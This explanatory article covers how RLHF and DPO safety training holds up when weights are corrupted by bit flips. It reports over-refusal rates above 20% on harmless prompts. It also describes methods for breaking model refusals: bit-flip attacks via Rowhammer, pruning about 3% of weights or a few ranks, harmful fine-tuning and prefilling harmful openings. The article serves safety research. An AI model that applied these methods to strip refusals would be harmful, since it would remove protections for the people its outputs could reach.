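# How RLHF-style safety training holds up when model weights are corrupted at the bit level

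## Safety training, stored weights and bit errors

Safety training teaches a language model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. The model computes a refusal the same way it computes any other reply, by combining the user's text, converted to numbers, with billions of stored numbers called weights. Computer memory holds the weights as bits (ones and zeros), and a particle from space or a worn-out chip can occasionally flip one by accident. An attacker can also flip bits on purpose, and a handful of flips may be enough to break a model's refusals. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, did this to ten open-source models with 5 to 25 flips each.

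### What a weight is

A language model is a function that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Nearly all models use a stack of layers known as a transformer, and they differ mainly in their weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers. Most weights are arranged in large tables, and each layer multiplies the output of the layer below by its own tables. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, they take up roughly 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes.

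Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, a program feeds the model a large amount of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1 that had to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governorship of Florida and the weekday on which 2009 began. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further rounds of training, called post-training, which include safety training.

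### How a model comes to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, write or generate a desired answer to each, and continue next-token training on these pairs, which makes each token of the desired answer more probable after its prompt. If some prompts are harmful and their desired answers are refusals, the model also learns to refuse.

This takes surprisingly few examples. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, mixed 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal, into 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Two models of 7 and 8 billion weights then rejected over 90% of harmful test prompts, and a model of 1.5 billion weights rejected over 75%. On their analysis the refusals carry over to new prompts because an update on one prompt also raises the probability of the same answer to other prompts, roughly in proportion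 to how similar the prompts are from the model's side. The carrying-over doesn't stop neatly at the harmful ones. The same models also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely sound bad, a failure that researchers call over-refusal. (A typical victim is the question of how to kill a Python process, which is about stopping a program.)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the fixed target answer with a score. The version that set the pattern came from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps:

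1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The model wrote answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the weights towards higher-scoring answers.

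When people rank a refusal above a harmful answer, RLHF rewards the model for refusing. It usually also includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one particular answer, while RLHF compares whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves much the same result with a simpler procedure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train a model directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred, without a reward model and without having the model write new answers during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order.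 In safety training, the preferred answer refuses the request and the dispreferred one complies. Such pairs can be hard to obtain. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sought to take both answers from its own fine-tuned model, but most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the model never complied.

Developers often run SFT before DPO, and the two stages seem to teach different things. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, concludes that SFT teaches a model how to refuse, while DPO teaches it when to refuse. In that study, SFT improved the wording of refusals. Adding DPO reduced false refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt.

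Commercial practice has moved somewhat away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its content policy allows. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a high-level answer to a borderline request can score well. Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 learned a sharper line between complying and refusing. The models in *PRISONBREAK*, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, are older still, and researchers have mostly measured whether this sharper behaviour survives bit errors.

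### No separate part for refusing

None of these methods adds a component to the finished model. InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same architecture and, as Ouyang and colleagues note, differ only in the fine-tuning. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained a small add-on set of weights on 80 harmful prompts with stock refusals and 80 harmless prompts with ordinary answers, then merged it into the original weights by adding the two sets of numbers together. The merged model has no separate refusal file or layer that someone could lock or back up, and a weight that helps it refuse a harmful request may also help it conjugate verbs.

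Refusal could still depend on some weights much more than on others, and how it does so varies with the training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the choice of training method changes how a model computes refusals internally. Operators can also put a separate filter before or after a model. The filter has its own weights, so whether it survives bit errors is a separate question from whether the model's own refusals do.

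### How memory stores a weight

Computers write most weights in floating point, which is scientific notation in binary. A floating-point number has three fields. The sign bit s makes it positive or negative, the exponent e sets its rough size as a power of two, and the mantissa m supplies the digits:

value = (-1)^s × 2^(e - bias) × 1.m

The bias is a fixed constant that lets the exponent field, which can only hold positive whole numbers and zero, stand for negative powers as well. (Zero and a few special values follow separate rules.)

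FP16, the standard 16-bit format, stores a weight as one sign bit, five exponent bits with a bias of 15, and ten mantissa bits. For example, the weight -0.109375 is -1.75 × 2^-4. Its exponent field holds -4 + 15 = 11, which is 01011 in binary, and its mantissa field holds the .75 as 1100000000. Flipping the third mantissa bit, which is worth an eighth, makes the weight -1.875 × 2^-4, or about -0.117, a change of 7%. Flipping the top exponent bit instead turns 01011 into 11011, which is 27. Subtracting the bias gives an exponent of 12, so the weight becomes -1.75 × 2^12, or -7,168, which is 65,536 times its original value.

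Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out how much different bit flips can change a number. Flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. Flipping one mantissa bit changes it by at most half its size, and flipping all of them changes it by less than its full size. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number, while flipping one from 1 to 0 divides it, which limits the damage because the number moves towards zero. Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and nearly all the weights in a language model are much smaller than 2, so flipping that bit will almost always make the weight far larger.

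In an experiment reported in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), researchers flipped single bits in a model's FP16 calculations while it answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell to about 63% when they flipped the top exponent bit and stayed between 80% and 93% when they flipped any other bit. These faults were in temporary calculations rather than stored weights, but flipping a given bit changes an FP16 number in the same way in both.

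Other formats divide up their bits differently. Bfloat16, which is very common in language models, also has 16 bits but gives eight to the exponent and only seven to the mantissa. This gives it a very wide range at lower precision, and it also means that a flipped bit can change a value by much more. Ko and colleagues point out that one flip can turn 0.5 into 2^127, a number with 39 digits. FP8 stores a floating-point number in eight bits and has two variants, named after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and E5M2 for the gradients computed during training. According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, the largest value is 448 in E4M3 and 57,344 in E5M2.

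INT8 and INT4 are whole numbers of eight and four bits, with no exponent. Developers use them for quantisation, which means storing weights in fewer bits to save memory. The software picks a scale for a group of weights, divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. An INT8 number runs from -128 to 127. With a scale of 1/128, the example weight becomes -14, because -14/128 is exactly -0.109375. Each bit of an INT8 number has a fixed place value (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128), so a single flip can move the number by at most 128 steps, which changes the weight by exactly 1 at this scale. The worst flip turns -14 into 114, and the weight into about 0.89.

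| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Range of values | -0.109375 after a flip of the top exponent bit (top bit for integers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | up to ±65,504 | -7,168 |
| bfloat16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | up to about ±3.4 × 10^38 | about -3.7 × 10^37 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1 / 4 / 3 | up to ±448 | -28 |
| INT8, scale 1/128 | none | -1 to 0.992 | 0.891 |
| INT4, scale 1/8 | none | -1 to 0.875 | 0.875 (from -0.125, the nearest storable value) |

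The last column shows how much a single flip can change a weight, not whether a model with that weight still refuses. An attacker who chooses where to flip a bit may not need a huge number, and a smaller error, such as 0.89 in place of -0.11, could be enough. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) derive the expected error for each kind of format and find the same contrast: place value limits the error in an integer, while a flip in a floating-point exponent can, in rare cases, multiply the value enormously. Their floating-point averages leave out flips that produce infinity or an invalid number, so if anything they understate the error.

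The bound on integers also depends on the scale remaining uncorrupted. The scale is stored in memory too, usually as a floating-point number, and many weights share it. If the scale of 1/128 above is stored in FP16 and its top exponent bit flips, it becomes 512. The stored -14 then represents -7,168 again, and every other weight in the group is multiplied by the same factor.

### Accidents, attacks and error correction

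Some bit flips are accidental. High-energy particles from cosmic rays and from traces of radioactive material in chip packaging can knock loose enough charge to flip a bit, and *V-ABFT* (2026) notes that smaller transistors need less charge to flip. Bits can also flip because hardware wears out or leaves the factory with defects. The stacked high-bandwidth memory beside modern AI chips is more prone to errors than ordinary server memory. Ko and colleagues compare two large surveys, which found 0.07 errors per device per month in ordinary DDR4 memory and 35 in an early generation of stacked memory, though the platforms and workloads differed. Newer stacked memory corrects many of its own errors, but Meta still attributed 72 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips, or about one every 18 hours, to memory errors that the hardware could not correct.

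Researchers who simulate accidental bit errors usually flip each bit independently with a small probability, called the bit error rate, so the place and direction of each flip are random. Real faults often come in clusters, as Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge, because one failing part can corrupt a run of neighbouring bits.

To flip bits deliberately, an attacker needs a way to alter memory that belongs to someone else, and the best-known is Rowhammer. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed tightly in rows. Accessing one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from the rows next to it, and if enough leaks before the memory is next refreshed, a bit there flips. A program can thus alter data that it has no permission to write or even read. In 2014, researchers tested 129 memory modules and found such flips in 110 of them. Rowhammer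 by itself disturbs whatever data is nearby, so a targeted attack also requires working out which bit of which weight to change and getting a flip to land there.

The standard protection against accidental flips is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to check it on every read. The common kind adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word, which can hold four 16-bit weights. It corrects any single wrong bit in the word and detects two wrong bits but can't correct them. Three or more wrong bits can go undetected or cause it to change the word to another wrong value. An error that is detected but not corrected typically stops the program, which interrupts service but keeps users from interacting with a damaged model. The danger to refusals comes from undetected flips. A model serving users reads its weights repeatedly but never rewrites them,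 so an undetected flip in a weight remains for every user until someone reloads the model.

### How researchers count refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests in a fixed set that the model answers instead of refusing. A judge classifies each reply. If the ASR is low before the bit flips and high after them, the model has largely stopped refusing these requests.

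The judge is nearly always another program, because there are thousands of replies to mark. A crude judge searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot", while better ones are language models. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, gave a reasoning model the content policy and had it mark each reply 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, with a written rubric for borderline cases. Different judges can mark the same reply differently, so ASRs from different papers may not be comparable, and careful studies check one judge against another. *How I Aligned Your Model* did this on a sample of 5,000 replies.

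Bit flips can damage a model so badly that it produces gibberish, which makes refusal hard to measure. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" will count gibberish as an answered request, while a stricter judge that checks for harmful content will count it as safe. Researchers therefore also measure general ability, using ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, to see whether the model still works. Tests of over-refusal are also useful because a damaged model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

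With these measures, the question of how safety training holds up under bit errors has two parts. The first is whether a model that still works after some of its stored bits change, accidentally or deliberately, continues to refuse harmful requests. The second is whether anything in the training protects that refusal. SFT, RLHF and DPO all adjust the weights based on an intact model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to them, and their standard forms don't test how the model behaves when a few of those weights are wrong.

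## What safety training optimises and where refusal sits in the weights

The formulas behind RLHF and DPO show why safety training has no built-in protection against corrupted weights.

### The RLHF and DPO objectives

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights and π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with those weights gives answer y to prompt x. RLHF looks for the weights that maximise

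E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is an average over training prompts and the current model's answers to them. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the current model's answers, so it is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the current model gives high probability to answers that are improbable under the reference model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

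Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to answers like those in the reward model's training data, because the reward model scores only those accurately. A model that drifts too far can end up writing strange answers that score well by mistake. The penalty also preserves variety, since the model might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

DPO works on pairs of answers. Call the preferred answer y_w (in safety training, the refusal) and the dispreferred one y_l. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

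−log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the model is identical to the reference model, both ratios are 1, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the refusal e² (about 7) times more probable than before and the harmful answer e³ (about 20) times less probable. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. This formula has no separate KL term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model.

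### What the objectives leave out

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, points out that in the objective behind DPO, only π_θ(y|x) depends on the weights being trained, while the reward and the reference model stay fixed. The weights therefore affect the objective only through the probabilities the model computes with exactly those weights. An objective that favoured robustness would also need to depend on the model's probabilities at slightly different weights, for example by averaging the loss at θ + δ over many small changes δ. Developers can add such a term, but standard RLHF and DPO don't include one.

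In a toy example, one model computes a "refuse this" signal with a single weight of 1, and another computes it by summing a hundred weights of 0.01, all applied to the same input. Setting one weight to zero removes the whole signal in the first model but only 1% of it in the second, though a flip that makes a weight enormous could swamp the signal in either. The training objective doesn't favour the sturdier model, because the two signals are identical and both models therefore get the same reward, KL penalty and DPO loss.

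The KL term penalises differences between the model's outputs and the reference model's outputs on training prompts, not differences in weights, and it applies only during training. A deployed model runs without the reward model and the reference model, so if a flipped bit makes it comply with a harmful request, no penalty applies and no process restores the weight. Even if someone kept the penalty running, it would pull the model towards its state before RLHF, when it may have refused less often.

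Any robustness to corrupted weights could therefore arise only as a by-product. Training might spread refusal over many weights, or reach weight values where small changes do little harm. Whether it does can't be worked out from the formulas and has to be checked in finished models.

### Reweighting what the model could already do

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible model for a given reward:

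π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. If β is 0.1 and a refusal scores one point higher than a harmful answer, the refusal's probability relative to the harmful answer's increases by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But the factor is never zero for any finite reward, so every answer that the reference model could have given keeps some probability.

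Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue more broadly that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing abilities but doesn't remove any, so the ability to write harmful answers survives safety training. They base this on studies of reasoning training, which are only indirect evidence about refusals. The exact solution supports them more directly, but real training never quite reaches it, and it describes the probabilities of answers, not what the weights store. If they are right, a corrupted weight only has to disturb this reweighting to bring back harmful answers, because the model already has the knowledge to write them.

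### The first few tokens

Much of the reweighting happens at the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team also tested the base version, which has had no safety training. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for the base version of Google's Gemma-7B dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining already makes a base model likely to continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training can get nearly all of its effect by making the apology probable.

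To check whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the safety-trained and base versions of models and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so the two versions continue a harmful answer in much the same way once it has begun. When the team supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

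The training methods make this outcome likely. In SFT, the model imitates example answers, and people don't naturally write answers that start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. RLHF scores answers that the model itself writes. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

The depth of safety training depends on the training method, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under the staged version. The shallowness also affects the model's output more than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn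 into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. The state clearly separated harmful from harmless answers, and the separation became cleaner as the answer got longer.

A bit error that changes the first few tokens might therefore be enough to turn a refusal into a full answer. Qi and colleagues found something similar with fine-tuning, though they didn't corrupt any weights. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and the model's output changed most in the first few tokens.

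### Which weights refusals depend on

One way to find out which weights matter for refusals is to delete some and see what the model loses. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this with the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat. They collected harmful requests with the model's refusals, and ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. For every weight w they then computed a score on each set:

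score = average of | w × ∂L/∂w |

L is the loss on the answers (the negative log of their probability), and ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight w. The product of w and ∂L/∂w estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero.

Deleting the weights with the highest scores on refusals did stop the refusals, but it also wrecked the model. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The team therefore took the weights with high scores on refusals and left out all those that also had high scores on ordinary instructions. Deleting the remainder, less than 3% of the weights, raised the ASR from 0 to over 90% and kept accuracy above 0.5. (The paper calls these single weights "neurons", a word that usually means something larger.)

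Wei and colleagues also tried removing larger pieces of the weights. A table of weights can be split into a sum of simple tables, which they call ranks, each of which detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A typical table in the smaller model has 4,096 ranks. The team removed the part of the weights that mattered for refusals, except where it overlapped with the ranks most important for ordinary instructions. Changing fewer than 100 ranks, or about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusals. In one setting, the ASR reached 71% in normal use and over 90% when an attacker also tampered with the prompt or with how the software picks tokens, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

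The rank result is the clearer of the two. All six tests offer a fixed choice of answers, so even a broken model scores 0.35. A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 is therefore about a third of the way to that score. The judge counted any reply, even gibberish, as a success if it lacked a typical refusal phrase. The team acknowledges that Llama-2-chat may not be typical.

The 3% is an estimate of how many weights contribute to refusals now, not how many an attacker would have to change. Three per cent of 7 billion is about 200 million weights, whereas Coalson and colleagues needed only 5 to 25 bit flips in *PRISONBREAK*. Both figures can be right because deletion sets a weight to zero, while a flip can make it thousands of times larger. The score also includes the weight's current value, so a weight near zero gets a low score even if giving it a large value would be disastrous.

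Other weights matter too. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that scored highest on refusals and fine-tuned the rest. Even with two-thirds of all weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions raised the attack success rate to 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. If so, freezing the most important weights wouldn't be enough to protect refusals from changes to other weights.

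### Does safety have a region of its own?

Several proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace, a set of directions in which moving the weights changes safety and little else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the dominant directions of the difference. Because alignment teaches much besides refusal, they repeated this with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

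Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the supposed safety directions. These directions captured the same share of both changes, and no more than randomly chosen directions did. Directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful change. The part they captured did improve mathematics more than an equally large part in random directions, and it also made harmful training more effective. The researchers conclude that the model learns easily in these directions, whatever it is learning.

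Removing the supposed safety directions didn't help either. When the team did this after fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Harmful and mathematical fine-tuning also had the greatest overlap of any pair, although one would expect alignment and harmful fine-tuning to use the same directions, since they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. The results held for a model whose safety training consisted only of DPO.

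A last experiment compared the internal activity that different prompts produce. Harmful prompts from two collections didn't consistently resemble each other more than they resembled mathematics questions. This test measures the dominant patterns of activity, so it could miss a narrower signal such as the refusal direction in a model's activations, which other researchers have linked to refusing.

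This finding and the 2024 result can both be true, because the two teams tested different things. Wei and colleagues showed that deleting a well-chosen set of weights can damage refusals far more than general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues showed that the directions in which safety training moved the weights also serve other learning. The deletion experiments gave some evidence of this overlap too, because the weights that mattered most for refusals were also vital to everything else. The difference between the results matters more for defence than for attack, because a defender who wants to protect safety separately needs a region of the weights that contains all of it, while an attacker needs only one change that breaks refusals and leaves the rest intact.

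### Curvature and sharp directions

A more recent line of work asks how quickly behaviour changes as the weights move. Picture the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and move the point by a small step Δθ. The KL divergence between the model's old and new answers is then approximately

½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the answers are to movement in each direction. There is no term proportional to Δθ itself, because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights haven't moved. Each principal direction of F has a curvature λ, and a step of length s along it costs ½λs². A direction with a large λ is called sharp, and one with a small λ is called flat.

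Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimated F for safe answers in small Qwen and Llama models and found that a few sharp directions accounted for most of the curvature. They also prove that a short step in a random direction raises the loss on average by s²/(2n) times the sum of all curvatures, where s is the step's length and n is the number of weights. In a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights, ten directions of curvature 1,000 and no curvature elsewhere, a step of length 0.01 along a sharp direction raises the loss by 0.05. A random step of the same length raises it by only about a billionth of that on average, because it points almost entirely in flat directions. This fits the idea of a safety basin, a region around an aligned model's weights within which random changes leave refusals intact.

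By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on something unrelated, such as mathematics, should also be harmless, yet it often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues explain this with three conditions:

1. Safety depends on a few sharp directions.
2. At the start, fine-tuning pushes the weights almost entirely in other directions.
3. The push changes direction as the weights move, and it turns towards the sharp directions.

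Let g be the slope of the fine-tuning loss and t the training time. For small t, the weights have moved by

−t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

plus smaller terms. By the second condition, the part proportional to t barely touches the sharp directions. By the third, the part proportional to t² does. Movement in the sharp directions therefore grows as t². Since damage grows with the square of that movement, it should grow as t⁴, which means that doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. Refusals would seem fine for a while and then fail abruptly.

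The proof assumes that the starting model is exactly optimal for safety (an appendix relaxes this), that the functions involved are smooth, and that training follows the slope continuously for a short time. It measures damage as lost probability on ideal answers, not as ASR. Under these assumptions, the proof supports the paper's claims that small movements in sharp directions do a lot of damage and that fine-tuning can drift into those directions. The final step to t⁴ has a gap because the formula for damage has an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t and could cancel the t⁴ effect. The published proof therefore doesn't establish the t⁴ law, though the law is plausible as a scaling argument.

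The experiments don't test it either. The team scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 after fine-tuning on seven datasets. When they retrained all the weights of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, its score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 school mathematics problems, to 3.65 after bad medical advice and to 4.51 after openly harmful answers. The extent to which each change reached into the sharp directions mostly distinguished the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. This didn't hold for LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains only a small add-on set of weights. Measuring the turning in the third condition took too much computation.

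Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, agree that safety depends on few directions but disagree about how sharp they are. In their starting model, the single sharpest direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, against 27% for science questions. Further safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. If safety training makes refusals less sensitive to small weight changes, that would be a by-product that its objectives allow. But the estimate uses the slope of the log-probability of the correct refusal, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of refusing, so part of the measured reduction may only reflect greater confidence.

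The flatness didn't protect refusals from fine-tuning. After 100 harmless examples, sharpness for refusals rose elevenfold in part of the last layer, and the ASR of one Llama model rose from 0 to 85.7%. General ability declined less, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 66% to 52%. A Qwen model with the same safety training lost only 3 points on MMLU, but its ASR reached 72.4%.

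Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disturbs the late step that turns recognition into a refusal. Copying the last layer's activity from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is limited evidence, because the last layer's activity almost directly determines the next token. Their recovery experiments are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0, and starting the reply with an apology cut it from 85.7% to 34.9%. They tested only SFT and DPO, on models of 7 to 8 billion weights, so RLHF may behave differently.

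### Small steps and large jumps

These theories of curvature concern fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly, whereas a bit flip changes only one. If the flip hits a low mantissa bit, the change is small and the curvature formula may still apply. Changing a randomly chosen weight by s then does as much damage on average as a random step of length s. But a random step mixes all the weights, so nearly all such steps are about equally harmless. Changes to single weights can differ enormously in the damage they do, and an attacker can search for the most damaging ones.

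A flip in the top exponent bit, however, moves the weight so far that the curvature at the starting point gives no bound on the damage. The theories don't automatically cover such jumps, so we can't use them to predict whether a model would still refuse after one. To find out, researchers have to corrupt the weights of real models and count the refusals.

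## How refusal holds up under random weight errors

Most researchers who measure refusal under random weight errors add a little noise to every weight at once, rather than flipping bits, and increase the noise until the model stops refusing. Aligned models tolerate a surprising amount of this noise, then stop refusing quite suddenly.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They picked a random direction d in the space of all weights, moved the model a distance α along it, and measured

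f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where S is the ASR of the model with the shifted weights. Some layers have much larger weights than others, so the same noise could swamp one layer and barely touch another. The team therefore rescaled the noise in each layer to the layer's own norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. At α = 0.1, each layer moves by 10% of its norm. If its weights are typically about 0.02 in size, this amounts to adding a random number of about 0.002 to each.

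The team varied α from -0.5 to 0.5. At each step, the model answered the first 80 prompts of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It always picked the most probable token, so its replies didn't vary by chance. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase.

Near α = 0, all four models refused about as reliably as they did with intact weights. Farther from 0, the ASR rose almost vertically. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a safety basin. They found the same shape when they changed the weights along two random directions at once. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2-Chat than for the 7-billion-weight version.

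In sample replies along one such direction, Llama-2-7B-Chat correctly solved an arithmetic problem about a company's spending at α = -0.25 and complied with a request for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but failed to solve the arithmetic problem, replying that the question was unclear. At α = -0.5 and α = 0.5, it produced gibberish in reply to both prompts.

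Because keyword scoring counts gibberish as an answered request, part of the high ASR at the ends of the range comes from models that could no longer answer anything. Keyword scoring can also count a reply as a refusal when it isn't one. This happened when the team gave the base version of Llama 2 the chat model's prompt format and the model repeated the safety instructions in the prompt. Peng and colleagues chose keyword scoring for its speed and cited evidence that its results agree closely with GPT-4's judgements, but agreement on coherent replies doesn't show how either method handles gibberish.

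LLaMAGuard 2, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, produced a similar shape on both AdvBench and a second set of prompts covering 11 prohibited uses, so the basin doesn't seem to be an artefact of the keywords. The team also checked fluency using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token. Llama-2-7B-Chat's perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. Between the edge of the basin and that point, the model still wrote fluently but often didn't refuse.

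To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE as the average of 100 - ASR over values of α drawn evenly from -0.5 to 0.5, excluding points where the ASR is 100. They averaged this score over three random directions. Llama 3 scored highest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, although with intact weights all four complied with at most 2.5% of AdvBench's 520 prompts.

Taken literally, the definition ignores the basin's width. A model that always refuses up to α = 0.1 and never beyond it scores 100, and so does one whose cutoff is 0.4. The paper describes VISAGE as a kind of average depth and suggests width as a separate measure. Small differences in the score may not mean much either, since the paper lists Vicuna-7B-v1.5 at 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another.

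Some of the robustness also comes from the prompt. Chat models usually run with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text, and Llama 2's includes an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content. An older Mistral model, v0.1, scored 74.11 with its default system prompt and 20.78 without one. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost less than 5 points without its prompt, so its refusals under noise depended much more on the weights.

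Random noise sometimes made models safer. Attackers can optimise a prompt to get past a particular model's refusals. Peng and colleagues found that such prompts often stopped working when the weights changed slightly, presumably because the attackers had fitted the prompts to the original weights. The evidence for Llama 2 is thin, because the team had only six of these prompts and only four worked on the intact model.

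### Refusal compared with other abilities

If random weight errors destroy refusal well before general ability, they will tend to produce capable models that comply with harmful requests, whereas errors that destroy both together will mostly produce useless models.

Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy) along one random direction. Scores changed gradually and sometimes improved slightly, and the algebra score peaked at α = 0.2. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

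Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, attribute the difference to scoring. They say the earlier study scored ability by the probabilities the model assigned to answers, which shift a little with every change in the weights. A model's written answer changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. When Chen and colleagues scored written answers, general knowledge, mathematics and coding all had basins too.

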